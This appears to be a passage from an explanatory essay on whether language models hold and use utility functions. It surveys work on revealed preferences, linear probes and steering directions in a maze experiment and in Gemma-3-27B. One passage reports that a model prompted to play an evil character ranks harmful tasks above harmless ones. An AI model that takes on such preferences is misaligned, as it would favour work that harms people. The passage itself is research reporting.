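Other language models judged the work and couldn't see the promised outcomes. The models being tested could clearly produce better or worse work, but the promise of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to its quality. This is strong evidence against assuming that a ranking of outcomes works as a motive. The ranking could still influence behaviour in other settings, since a model might treat a sponsor's promise as irrelevant to how it writes an essay but act on its preferences when it controls the outcome directly.

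*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitably demanding standard. A fitted preference should explain behaviour in several strategic games and agree with independent measurements of the same preference. In the test described in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), researchers tell a model to adopt a particular cost function, then estimate from its decisions whether its implied costs have moved towards that function. Like the change of motor in the running example, both tests check whether a cost function fitted in one situation still works in another.

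### Whether the model uses the utility

Even a cost function that passes these tests may exist only in the observer's description. Suppose one controller in the running example multiplies every error by a stored number, 0.618, while another compares the predicted costs of different actions at every step. They behave identically, so an observer would fit x² + u² to both, but only the second computes a cost.

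Researchers can look for a utility function inside a language model. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. In larger models, probes applied to the internal representation of an outcome predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the model contains information about the utilities, but not that it uses that information to choose.

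Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a text-based maze. A message sometimes announced that a wind would soon carry the agent to a reward or a punishment. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones. Pushing the activity along this direction changed 3.8 per cent of the model's actions, compared with at most 1 per cent for random directions. But removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303 on their scale. Activity along this direction could therefore affect the model's actions, but its normal response to the announcements mostly didn't depend on it.

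Reinforcement learning in the maze increased that dependence. Removing such directions at three places in the network reduced the difference in behaviour by 2 per cent before training and 19 per cent afterwards. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a model may come to rely more on an internal measure of value when a reward shapes its behaviour.

Results from other models also differ. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies an internal direction related to both preferences and confidence, but increasing an option's value along that direction in the user's message didn't make the model choose the option more often. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that did affect choices. They trained a probe on the model's choices between tasks, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the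 fitted utilities of new tasks. When they moved one task's representation up along the probe's direction and the other's down, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99 per cent. Reversing the shifts lowered it to about 1 per cent.

This is the best evidence here that a model can use something like a utility to choose, but the values depended on the character the model was playing. It scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones as a helpful assistant, and the order reversed when it was prompted to play an evil character. The same direction also steered the choices of the other characters that Gilg and colleagues tested. The model seems to reuse part of its machinery for comparing options, while the prompt changes which options score well. A utility function fitted to the assistant's choices would therefore not describe the model in every role.
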